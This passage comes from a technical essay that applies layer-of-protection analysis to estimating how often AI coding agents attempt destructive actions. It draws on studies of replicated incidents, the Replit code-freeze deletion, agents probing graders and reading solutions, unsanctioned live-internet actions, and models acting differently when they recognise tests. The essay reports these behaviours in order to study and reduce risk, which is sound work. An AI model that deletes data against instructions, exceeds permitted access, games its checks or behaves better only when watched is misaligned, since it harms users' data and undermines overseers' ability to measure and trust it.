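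An invented example shows what the line implies. Suppose that the riskiest 1% of a company's test prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 1%. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so the exponent has shrunk by a third. On a straight line it shrinks by a third again with every further factor of ten:

| Share of prompts | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
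|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻³ = 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻² = 1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻¹·³³ = 4.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁰·⁸⁹ = 13% | Forecast |

#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. They had a model write the requests and measured the probability of a harmful answer to each. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000.

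The average error across the tests was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts had errors below one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these errors were small in absolute terms, but an initiating event frequency depends on such tiny probabilities. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for this method.

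For misaligned actions, the team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different system prompts (standing instructions that set its role) and multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average error for the highest probability was only 0.06 powers of ten, but many of these probabilities were already high. The error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the simpler method, in cases where no system prompt in the test set gave the model more than a 50% chance of choosing the misaligned answer. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's choice on a written question may not match what it does when it can act freely.

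The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use. The paper varies only the number of prompts, not their kind, so it does not test what happens when users give an agent new kinds of tasks. Each forecast depends on ten scores, so a different test set can change it considerably. In the main experiments, the team checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set contained, because measuring the ground truth for millions of prompts would have cost too much.

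#### Using it for a yearly frequency

LOPA uses the expected number of attempts per year, which is the sum of the elicitation probabilities over all the prompts run that year. The highest single probability adds little to that sum. In the invented table, running the riskiest of 100,000 prompts once would add about 0.13 expected attempts. The hundred riskiest prompts would each have at least a 1% chance of eliciting an attempt, so running each of them once would add at least one expected attempt in total.

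Aggregate risk, as Jones and colleagues define it, is a closer match. It is the probability of at least one occurrence when the model answers every prompt once. If the attempts are independent, an aggregate risk of 63% corresponds to an average of one attempt, since 1 − e⁻¹ is 0.63. Their forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, a factor of 20. The exact intervals for the invented company's two strata with events are narrower than that, so counting is the better method where the company's logs contain even two attempts.

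For code editing, where the company has recorded no attempts, the difficulty is measuring the elicitation probabilities. For short answers, Jones and colleagues could usually calculate the probability of one specific text directly from the model. An attempt to delete a datastore can come at the end of many tool calls and take many forms, so the company would have to run each task repeatedly in a sandbox. At its average rate of about one attempt in 10,200 sessions, running 1,000 tasks 100 times each (100,000 runs) would produce about ten attempts. These might come from only two or three tasks, and the method needs ten tasks with an estimated probability above zero. The company could stop early on tasks that look safe, as the paper suggests, and spend the runs on the others.

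Later work aims to reduce the computation these measurements need. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual rare events with adaptive sampling, and proposes its estimates as inputs for the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also estimates the risk of each prompt before applying extreme value theory. It fits on 30% of its 7,725 prompts and checks against the other 70%, so it extrapolates by a factor of just over two, a much easier test than a factor of 100. The prompts are 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals, so they are less varied than 7,725 separately written prompts would be.

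Searching for the worst prompts can also find rare failures, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary prompts would cause them, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains. The paper's method, RARETRAP, is meant to do both. It induced severe resource consumption in 12 models and estimated how often that would occur under a chosen distribution of prompts. A company would still have to show that the distribution resembled the prompts in its own work.

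*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) keeps the Gumbel-tail forecasting method fixed and instead trains the agent so that risk scores from a small set of tasks predict the highest scores on a larger set. A more predictable agent isn't necessarily safer. The scores also concern the worst task, so a company would still need to count attempts to estimate how many to expect in a year.

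## Using tests, replicated incidents and incident registries

A company can also learn about rare attempts by staging the situations that lead to them. Its logs may contain only one session in which a project's tests pointed to the production database, but it can recreate that situation in a sandbox and run its agent a hundred times. The rate it measures applies only to the situation tested. Benchmark designers usually choose situations where they expect some agents to fail, so damage in 25% of benchmark runs does not imply damage in 25% of real sessions.

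### From a test rate to a yearly frequency

The analyst also needs the situation's prevalence, the share of real sessions that contain it:

attempts per session = share of sessions containing the situation × probability of an attempt given the situation

The test supplies the second factor, and the company has to find the first in its own logs and settings. Suppose the invented company tests its agent on projects whose tests would delete production data, and the agent runs those tests 25% of the time. If one real session in 2,500 contains the same situation, the rate is 0.0004 × 0.25 = 0.0001, or one attempt in 10,000 sessions. The yearly figure depends on the prevalence as much as on the test result:

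| Share of sessions containing the situation | Attempts per session at a 25% test rate | Attempts in 200,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 |

If several situations can lead to the same harm, the analyst does the calculation for each and adds the results.

Both factors must describe the same situation. The company runs about 9,000 unflagged sessions a year in which an agent executes code with a database connection. Multiplying 9,000 by 25% would predict 2,250 attempts, more than a hundred times the estimate from the logs, because the code in most of these sessions would not delete production data. If the definition of the situation already includes access to production, the analyst must not multiply by the probability of access later in the formula.

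The definition should also cover what the agent reads, because one added note can greatly reduce the rate of harm. Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated incidents in which a model had already caused harm in at least two of three runs. Without any change, the five models they used caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions. They then followed each tool output with a note naming the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would drop the production database. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and the other models in at most 62%. With a neutral note of the same length, the models still caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. A company whose documentation already carries such a warning therefore cannot use a rate measured without it.

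### Replicating reported incidents

Those simulated incidents come from ROGUE-AI, a project in which Wang and colleagues rebuilt publicly reported failures offline. They collected 253 reports, verified 244, and kept the 199 in which the agent's own choice of action caused the harm and which they could rebuild without training a model. AI agents then built 108 replications of 96 incidents. A model from a different vendor reviewed each replication, and ordinary code checked the final state of the environment for harm.

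The aim was to test the cause that each report blamed. For 106 of the 108 replications, there is at least one control, a version of the same task meant to lack only that cause. In seven of the replications that reproduced the harm, no control isolates the cause properly, so part of the measured difference may come from something else. Each model ran each version three times:

| Model | Runs with harm, blamed cause present | Runs with harm, controls |
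|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% |

The control percentages are rounded. For instance, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 1 of 549 control sessions. These are rates of harm, but the researchers added no safeguards in these runs, so the rates should be close to rates of successful attempts.

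The averages depend heavily on which incidents are in the set. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, some did in 39, and none did in 51. Differences between replications account for 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models account for only 2%.

Wang and colleagues also ran 15 of the replications another 30 or 60 times each with GPT-5.6-luna. Five never produced harm and four produced it every time, including one in which a cleanup script reaches the user's home directory. For a situation like the cleanup script, the second factor is close to 1, so the yearly frequency nearly equals the number of times the situation arises in a year.

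The paper's headline figure is that 89% of the replications reproduced the reported harm. A replication counts as reproduced if any model caused the harm at least once, so the figure is not a failure rate. For the 51 replications that the five models had handled safely, the team tried older and weaker models, gave the agent more turns or restored details missing from the first build. These changes reproduced the harm in 39 of them.

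#### The Replit deletion

The Replit deletion during a code freeze is the project's running example. The customer had told the agent many times not to change anything without permission, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. In the replication, running the tests wipes the production records. The models deleted the records in about half of the sessions, but in none of the 15 control sessions.

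That half is an average over models that behaved very differently. GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 6 runs or in 60 later ones. GPT-5.6-sol deleted nothing in 3 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the records in 1 of 3. Most of the deletions must therefore have come from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

At a prevalence of 1 in 2,500, the invented company would have 80 such sessions a year. Multiplying by a half gives 40 attempts. If the company's agent ran on GPT-5.6-luna, the 60 repetitions without an attempt would give a 95% upper limit of 3/60, or 5%, which is 4 attempts a year. An analyst should therefore use the rate for the model the company runs. Rerunning the whole set cost only $0.54 to $47 per model. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which the researchers added later, caused harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications it could complete, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models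 on the same replications.

#### Results for shipped products

A research harness may behave differently from a commercial product, so Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex CLI (with GPT-5.6-sol) and Anthropic's Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6) through ten replications of destructive actions, three times each. Both products ran unattended, with approval prompts switched off.

Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 runs, all of them replications of the same incident. In the original incident, a user asked an agent to reorganise documents whose contents were stored in iCloud. The computer held only empty placeholders, and the agent copied these and deleted the originals. Both products repeated this mistake in all three runs of the replication.

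Neither product caused any harm in the other nine replications. These covered a command that tears down servers based on an outdated state file, an agent that deletes and recreates a whole environment, and the Replit deletion, where both products stopped to ask for permission. The same models caused harm in 3 and 4 of 30 runs in the researchers' own harness, so the choice of harness made little difference here.

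The 10% average would mislead a company that applied it to its own work, since failures occurred in every run of one situation and in no runs of the other nine. Three runs without a failure are also weak evidence about any one of those nine, because they are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%.

### What selecting reported incidents does to the rates

Incidents reach the news because an agent failed, so a set of reported incidents overrepresents situations where agents fail easily. For example, suppose 1,000 hazardous situations each arise once. An agent has a 90% chance of causing harm in ten of them and a 1% chance in the other 990, so the average chance is about 1.9%. On average, the dangerous ten produce 9 failures and the rest produce 9.9. If researchers replicate every failure, nearly half of their replications come from the dangerous ten, and the average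 harm rate in the replications is about 43%, more than 20 times the true average.

Other effects work in the opposite direction. Reports often omit details that made the harm likely. Seven of the 12 replications that never reproduced the incident concern destructive actions or cloud operations, and their reports describe the harmful command but little of the session before it. Some published failures may also no longer occur in current models. With no change to the replications, older or weaker models reproduced 23 of the 51 incidents that the main five models had avoided.

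The mix of causes in the catalogue depends on who published the case. Of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, 88 involved an adversary, but 62 of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm had no attacker. In those 62, the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task, such as a production path in a settings file. Data loss was the most common result, occurring in 32 of the 72 real-world incidents. A benchmark of planted instructions would therefore leave out most of what the invented company has reason to worry about.

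None of this affects the prevalence, which an incident report never contains. The company cannot learn from the Replit report how many of its own projects share a test database with production.

### Injected errors and repair tasks

Jha and colleagues tested a broader situation, in which an agent meets an error during a simple task. They used seven errors, including a web page that returns "not found", a protected file and a site that limits requests. At least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity occurred in 1,297 of the 2,000 runs with an error (65%). In 406 successful runs of the same tasks without an error, their grader flagged two behaviours of low severity and one of medium severity.

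The contrast is persuasive evidence that errors provoke unsafe behaviour. The 65% average is harder to use, partly because the researchers chose the mix of errors. In the main experiments with GPT-5, more than half of the runs with an error used the "not found" page, and those 480 runs produced 464 unsafe behaviours. The 72 runs with a missing software package produced six. A company whose agents mostly run into missing packages should expect a much lower rate of unsafe behaviour than the average implies.

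None of the 13 categories of behaviour is the invented company's harm, the deletion of a datastore, either. They include searching through unrelated files, weakening security settings and emailing strangers for help. If 2% of the company's sessions hit comparable errors, the bridge formula would give 0.02 × 0.65 = 0.013, or 2,600 sessions a year with some unsafe behaviour. We don't know how many of those would include an attempt to delete a datastore.

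*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested work closer to the company's infrastructure and database strata. It ran 18 combinations of agent software and model on 12 repair tasks, such as recovering a damaged database or a degraded storage cluster, with three attempts at each. The agents had full administrator rights. A model then reviewed the 16,511 recorded commands and flagged 27 as dangerous, in 16 of the 515 runs that had logs. Only three of the 27 were destructive operations on files, including deleting live database replicas. Two disabled a security control across a whole cluster, and the other 22 were attempts to look into the grading system.

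Gao and colleagues say these counts are not a "calibrated risk rate". They kept only the positive findings, so the model may never have properly reviewed some of the unflagged commands. Some combinations were also missing more logs than others, and one had logs for only 1 of its 36 runs.

Applying the benchmark's rate of destructive commands to the company's 8 million tool calls would predict about 1,450 a year. That is far too many, because every task in the benchmark starts with a broken system. However, the count of three destructive commands is probably too low for the benchmark itself. Of the 18 combinations, 13 opened a damaged database before saving its recovery log in at least one of their attempts, which can erase the data needed for the repair. Only two of the 18 were flagged for any destructive file operation.

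### Actions and affected runs

Both studies count more than one thing. In the experiments of Jha and colleagues, runs with unsafe behaviour contained two instances on average, so the rate of unsafe behaviours per run is about twice the share of runs affected.

In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a result that shows the difference between the share of runs affected and the number of actions per run. Agents attempted cyber security exercises in 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. All 19 came from 10 runs. The share of runs affected is 10/122, or 8%, while the average number of actions per run is 19/122, or 0.16. Reading 0.16 as "16% of runs" would nearly double the apparent risk.

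The figure LOPA needs depends on how the event is defined. The invented company counts one event per datastore in each session. A similar rule of one event per organisation in each run would put the institute's total between 10 and 19, depending on how many different organisations each run targeted. The uncertainty is also larger than it would be for 19 independent events, because actions within a run may well share a cause.

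According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters for the exercise, and some of the prompts contained mistakes. Very few ordinary coding sessions combine these conditions, so the first factor in the bridge formula would be close to zero for the invented company. One model took 17 of the 19 actions. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's statement that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm.

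### When a model recognises a test

The bridge formula also assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a test as at work. A model that recognises a test may be more careful than usual, in which case the measured rate is too low. If s is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, then

test rate = s × attempt probability when it recognises the test + (1 − s) × attempt probability when it does not

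If a model makes an attempt in 25% of test runs, but recognises half of the runs as tests and never makes an attempt in those, the probability of an attempt in real work is 50%. The error can be larger when no attempts are seen. If the model recognises 270 of 300 runs as tests and behaves well in all 270 for that reason, only the other 30 are evidence about real work, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 10% instead of 1%.

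Nobody can observe s directly. A model may write that it suspects a test, but it could also notice the test without mentioning it. Researchers can at least remove obvious clues. Wang and colleagues avoided tool names that would reveal the purpose of a replication, and used a real command line for the destructive tasks because a simulated one would hide how commands find their targets.

They also ran two checks related to recognition. They gave three models the opening of each of the 108 replications, and the models named the right incident for only 12. Seven of those 12 had produced harm in the main runs, compared with 48 of the other 96, so recognising the incident did not obviously make models safer. In four replications, the agent's input contained a sentence about scoring or a deadline that was not in the original report. Harm occurred in 27 of 59 sessions with the sentence and 27 of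 57 without it. Both results are mildly reassuring, but the models could still have believed that all of these sandboxes were tests.

Recognition can also make behaviour worse. In *InfraBench*, agents made 22 attempts to look into the grading system, which could not have happened in a workplace without a grader. One combination of agent and model ran the grading script and read the score files, and another fetched the published solution twice. An analyst should leave such actions out of a rate for real work, unless the agent's real tasks also have automatic checks that it could tamper with.

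#### Testing on real work

Tests can avoid this problem by starting from real sessions. The invented company could choose past sessions at random, restore each project's files in a sandbox, provide a copy of the datastore under the same name and give the agent the user's original request. The agent would then see ordinary work, including its clutter. Because the sessions are a random sample, the result would be a rate per session, with no need for a separate estimate of prevalence.

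At a rate of one attempt in about 10,200 sessions, however, 10,000 replays would produce only about one attempt. The company would do better to replay more of its infrastructure and database sessions and weight the results as it does when it samples logs. Replays also differ from real sessions because the user is not there to answer questions and the sandbox has to simulate outside services, perhaps badly enough for the model to detect the difference.

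Developers have tried parts of this approach. Apollo Research's synthetic attacks ran in real coding sessions, but they tested Anthropic's classifier, not how often an agent would attempt harm. OpenAI's limited internal use of a long-running model was not staged, but any damage would be real, so such use needs restricted access and close monitoring.

### What a registry can supply

Registries collect incidents that have already become public. For the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, such as security advisories, company disclosures and press reports, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, one for each disclosed event, coordinated advisory, attack campaign or distinct vulnerability. A campaign with thousands of victims therefore counts the same as a single deleted database. A vulnerability and a later attack that exploits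 it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and whether it harmed anyone has to be judged separately.

These rules prevent double counting, but they don't provide a denominator, because nobody knows how many agent sessions took place without a disclosure. If the press reported 30 database deletions in a year when agents worldwide ran a billion sessions, the rate would be one reported deletion per 33 million sessions. The invented company's estimate is one attempt per 10,200 sessions or so, which is over 3,000 times as high. Both figures could be right, because safeguards block many attempts, backups restore the data after others, and most companies do not announce their accidents.

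Percentages within the registry have a similar weakness. Real harm occurred in 38% of the records, but that share reflects the mix of sources:

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved real harm. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises this share to 40%. If security researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share would fall even if agents became no safer.

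Comparisons between types of agent are no more reliable. Of those 336 records, 8% of the ones for assistants involved real harm, compared with 54% of the ones for fully autonomous systems. This difference does not by itself show that autonomy is dangerous, because most of the records for assistants are vulnerability disclosures, which hardly ever involve real harm. Kumar and colleagues decline to draw any conclusion about autonomy from it. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how the registry presents incidents.

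The number of reported incidents eligible for ROGUE-AI grew from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Agent use also grew quickly over this period, so the rate of incidents per session may have risen or fallen.

Registries are better for identifying causes. Each record in the Agent Incident Registry includes a quotation from its source and a description of what triggered the event, what the agent could do and what followed. Severity is harder to determine. The registry separates real harm from demonstrations, but few sources include how much money the victim lost or whether anyone could reverse the action. The sources for 390 of the 487 records also contain no information on how safeguards performed, so analysts cannot derive a probability of failure on demand from the registry.

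In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) attribute such gaps partly to voluntary and largely public reporting, which leads companies to leave out sensitive material such as the agent's reasoning text or browsing history. They recommend that developers and companies using agents keep activity logs and details of the tools involved, and give them to investigators on request.

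For the invented company, the registry is most useful as a list of situations to look for. An analyst who reads the Replit record can check whether any of the company's projects have tests that reach production. Suppose a search of the settings files finds three such projects, and agents have reason to run those tests in 30 code-editing sessions a year. The company stages the situation 40 times with its own model and instructions, and the agent runs the tests in 10 of the 40 trials, a rate of 0.25. The bridge formula gives 30 × 0.25 = 7.5 attempts a year.

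That estimate of 7.5 attempts a year is higher than the 2.1 the company had estimated for all code editing after finding no attempts in 40,000 sessions. The two results are compatible, because at 7.5 attempts a year reviewers should have expected about 1.8 in the sessions they read and would have found none about 17% of the time. The company can remove this source of attempts by giving the three projects a temporary test database, and then keep its overall estimate of 19.6 a year.

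## Enabling conditions such as production access and absent approval

The invented company's 19.6 attempts a year include many that could not have destroyed anything. Reviewers judged every call as if the agent had access to production, but in most sessions the agent could not reach production credentials, so the deletion would have failed. The analyst therefore multiplies each stratum's estimate by the probability that the agent had production access, and then by the probability that nobody stopped the call at the approval prompt.

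### What the guidelines allow

CCPS published guidelines on enabling conditions and conditional modifiers in 2013. According to AIChE's summary, multiplying the initiating event frequency by the enabling condition's probability must give how many times a year the plant enters an abnormal situation that could lead to the loss. Most LOPA scenarios have no enabling condition.

AIChE's *When AND When NOT to Use Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers* says an enabling condition should be independent of the rest of the sequence. The analyst also needs enough data to quantify it, and the company needs the means to keep the estimate valid. Some companies credit a condition only if it lowers the frequency by at least a factor of ten.

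Conditions that hold for only part of the time are easy to get wrong. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events*, describe a chemical reaction that takes eight hours per batch. Losing the cooling causes a runaway reaction only during a critical two hours. Suppose the plant runs 200 batches a year and loses its cooling once in ten years. The tempting calculation is

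200 × 2 hours / 8,760 hours = 0.046

0.1 per year × 0.046 = 0.0046 per year

or one runaway in about 220 years. But if the cooling fails an hour before the critical period and nobody notices, the batch enters that period without cooling. In the worst case, where every failure goes unnoticed until then, the frequency is 0.1 per year, or 22 times as high. The guidelines therefore allow the time fraction only for failures that show themselves almost at once, or where the plant reliably finds and corrects hidden ones before each critical period.

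Agents can also leave hidden failures behind. Suppose an agent without production access writes a cleanup script that would delete the orders datastore, and that night a deployment pipeline runs the script with its own credentials and deletes the data. The company should either count the pipeline's credentials as within the agent's reach or analyse such scripts as a separate scenario.

A yearly average can also obscure what AIChE calls peak risk, the risk of an activity while it is going on. If the company gave agents production access for one weekend a year, to migrate its data, a time fraction of 2/365 would greatly reduce the yearly frequency. The risk during that weekend would still be as high as if the agents always had access, so the company should assess it separately.

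#### Whether to use them at all

Bridges and colleagues advise against enabling conditions in general. They have worked with about 200 clients and say they have not found an operating company that checks these conditions often enough or manages changes to them. They reviewed some 200 scenarios for one large client and concluded that the time fraction was wrong essentially every time the client had used it. They judged the client by their own rules, but they also give a reason to expect errors. The client had set its target so low that it could reach it only by adding such factors.

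Chastain, in *Use and Misuse of Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers*, calls these conditions and modifiers some of the most contentious factors in LOPA but thinks they make the estimate of risk to people more accurate. Primatech's *Addressing Enablers in LOPA* warns that leaving out enabling conditions can make results overly conservative.

For the invented company, leaving out access would nearly triple the estimate. The objection about checking is also weaker here, because software can scan for production credentials every night. But a developer can add a password to a settings file in seconds, so the factor goes out of date faster than most numbers in a chemical plant. A sensible rule is to set it to 1 whenever the scans lapse.

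### Measuring four conditions

The company should measure the share of sessions in each stratum that meet each condition, and record the method and date beside each figure.

| Condition | Where to look | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Production credentials within reach | A scan of everything the session's account can read, and a check of what each credential permits | Counting only the credentials that somebody gave the agent on purpose |
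| Tests that share a live database | Configuration records for the address the tests connect to | Trusting a name such as "staging" |
| Approval prompts switched off | Session metadata for the permission mode and any standing approvals at the time of each call | Recording only the mode in which the session started |
| Unattended run | Session metadata for what started the session and when the user last typed something | Assuming that an open session has somebody watching it |

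The credential scan has to cover every credential the agent could find, because agents search for others when a login fails. A read-only credential should not count, since it can't delete anything. A password that somebody left in a file by mistake is strictly a failure, which an enabling condition is not supposed to be. The calculation still works if the analyst enters the share of sessions in which the password was present, not the number of times a year that somebody leaves one.

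A test database shared with production, the hazard in the Replit incident, is a special case of production access. A session whose tests use such a database has production access by definition, so multiplying the probability of a shared database by the probability of production access would count the same condition twice.

Unattended runs and switched-off approval prompts overlap in a similar way. An unattended run stops at the first prompt and waits, so people who leave agents running overnight tend to switch the prompts off. If 25% of sessions have no prompts and the same 25% are unattended, both conditions hold in 25% of sessions, but multiplying the shares would give about 6%.

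A company can lower all of these numbers as well as measure them. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping production credentials inaccessible to the agent, and a company that does so should see the effect in its next scan.

### Production access, stratum by stratum

Suppose the company's scans find production access in 2% of code-editing sessions, 20% of infrastructure sessions and 50% of database sessions:

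| Stratum | Attempts a year | Sessions with access | Attempts a year with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code editing | 2.1 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Infrastructure | 6.3 | 20% | 1.3 |
| Database maintenance | 11.3 | 50% | 5.6 |
| Total | 19.6 | 6.2% | 6.9 |

About 6.9 attempts a year could therefore reach a production datastore. The 6.2% in the last row is the share of all sessions that have access (12,400 of 200,000). Multiplying total attempts by this share gives 19.6 × 0.062 = 1.2 attempts a year, which is too low by a factor of almost six.

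The shortcut fails because it treats access and attempts as independent, when both are far more common in database work. Code editing accounts for 85% of the sessions, so it largely determines the average, but it produces only about a tenth of the attempts.

The total in the table would rise from 6.9 to 8.0 if the true share for database maintenance were 60%, but by only 0.04 if the share for code editing were 4% instead of 2%. The company should therefore put most of its effort into scanning database sessions, where an accurate share matters more.

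#### Dependence within a stratum

Calculating by stratum removes only the dependence between strata. The calculation still assumes that, within database maintenance, sessions with access are no more likely to contain an attempt than sessions without it. That may well be false, because users who want work done on production data also supply the credentials.

What the formula needs is the share of attempts that had access. Let s be the share of sessions with access, and suppose that attempts are R times as frequent in those sessions as in the others. Then

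share of attempts with access = R × s / (R × s + 1 − s)

When R is 1, this equals s. When R is 3, the shares rise to 6% for code editing, 43% for infrastructure and 75% for database maintenance, and the total becomes 11.2 attempts a year. If every attempt had access, the total would reach its maximum of 19.6.

The company could look up in which of its six attempts the agent had access, but six cases are too few to show much. If R is 1, the agent should have had access in about 2.4 of them. It would have had access in four or more 17% of the time by chance, so even four would be weak evidence that attempts depend on access. A more common event, such as any command that the filter blocks, would give a better estimate of R, provided it depends on access in the same way.

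Sometimes the dependence is obvious in advance. Three projects had tests that reached production, and before the company separated their test databases, it expected 7.5 attempts a year from those projects. All of those attempts would have had access, because access to production was what made the tests dangerous. Applying the 2% for code editing would have given 0.15 a year, which is 50 times too low.

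An analyst can allow for this kind of doubt by rounding. Primatech suggests that an analyst may set a factor to 1 if its probability is 0.5 or more. Rounding up the factor for database maintenance raises the total to 12.5 attempts a year. Under the stricter rule that a condition must lower the frequency at least tenfold to count, only the 2% for code editing would qualify, and the total would be 17.5. The company keeps 6.9 as its best estimate because it scans for access directly, but it should also report 11.2 or 12.5.

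### Counting access twice

The rate of attempts may already include the condition. Suppose that, to save storage, the company had kept full logs only for sessions with production credentials. In database maintenance that is 5,000 sessions a year. Reviewers read 2,000 of them and find two attempts, so the Jeffreys estimate is

5,000 × 2.5/2,000 = 6.3 attempts a year

Every one of these sessions had access, so 6.3 is already the frequency of attempts with access. An analyst who sees "sessions with access: 50%" in the scan results and multiplies by 50% again gets 3.1, half the correct figure. The error is larger when the condition is rarer, so in code editing, multiplying by 2% a second time would make the result 50 times too low.

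If a company's search rule flags only calls that use production credentials, and reviewers read only the flagged sessions, the count will leave out attempts made without production access. This mistake is easy to miss because nothing in the final spreadsheet would show it.

To avoid the error, the analyst can write down which sessions the rate describes. If the rate is per session with access, the analyst multiplies it only by the number of sessions that have access; otherwise, the analyst multiplies it by the total number of sessions and then, once, by the fraction that have access.

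### Approval by a person

The next factor is the share of these 6.9 attempts that no person stops. An analyst might treat switched-off permission prompts as an ordinary enabling condition and multiply by the share of sessions without them. Claude Code users can choose a mode that bypasses these prompts, and Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive sessions start in this mode.

Multiplying 6.9 by 0.25 gives 1.7 attempts a year. This assumes that whenever a prompt appears, the user reads it and refuses the call if it is dangerous. Users approve 97% of the prompts they see. That doesn't prove they are careless, because most prompts concern routine commands, and a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% were harmless. The analyst instead needs the share of dangerous calls that people approve.

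In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor, Anthropic measured how often people approve dangerous commands. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused and the other 86.4% approved.

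An attempt goes ahead if there is no prompt, or if there is a prompt and the user approves it:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.864 = 0.90

6.9 per year × 0.90 = 6.2 per year

Approval by a person therefore removes only about one attempt in ten.

Because the testers caught so little, the share of sessions with prompts hardly affects how many attempts go ahead. The figure would be 6.0 a year if every session had prompts, compared with 6.9 if none did. That helps, because the 25% is probably too low as a measure of missing prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had by June 2026 written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover any command that starts a Python or Node program, which can do almost anything. A session can therefore have prompts switched on and still show none when a script deletes something. The 62% is too high, because it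 is the share of users who have ever bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, not the share of sessions in which they did.

#### How far to trust the experiment

Sampling error adds little uncertainty. With 1,053 testers, the 95% interval for the share who refused is about 12% to 16%, and using either end of that range barely changes the result.

The setting is a larger concern because the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was damaged, so real developers may be more careful. If developers caught half of all dangerous calls, the factor would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.63, and 4.3 attempts a year would go ahead. Other features of the study suggest that developers could catch fewer dangerous calls than the testers did. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more attentive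 than usual. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas a real developer may be asked only for permission to run the tests.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it makes Claude Code and published the figures to explain why it was replacing most approval prompts with auto mode by default. An independent study of developers at work would be stronger evidence. A company can run a small study of its own by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands in the approval prompts its developers see.

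The testers also became less careful as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The company's yearly figure changes from 6.2 to 6.0 with the early rate and to 6.7 with the late rate. A company with long database sessions should use the higher figure.

People seem to check some requests more carefully than others. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some of the plan rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but the difference makes it plausible that people would pay more attention to a rare prompt, shown only for production deletions, than to a routine one. The company would have to test this before claiming a better factor.

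The 25% may also be out of date, because from 14 August 2026 new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans start in auto mode unless the user has chosen otherwise. A company whose agents run in auto mode should drop the 0.90 and use the classifier's miss rate as the probability of failure on demand. The number of attempts that go ahead each year would then be 0.8 at the 11% miss rate from the experiment, or 1.2 at the 17% miss rate for real overeager actions.

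#### A bypassed prompt and an absent person

Somebody may be watching a session that runs without approval prompts. The Decoder reports that new users in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users do so more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Instead of approving each step, they intervene when something looks wrong.

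Supervision by a person who is watching without a prompt can stop an agent that spends ten minutes working towards a harmful action, but it is much less useful against a single command that deletes a datastore in seconds. The invented company therefore gives no credit for it, although it might for a slower harm, such as an agent running up a large cloud bill over several hours.

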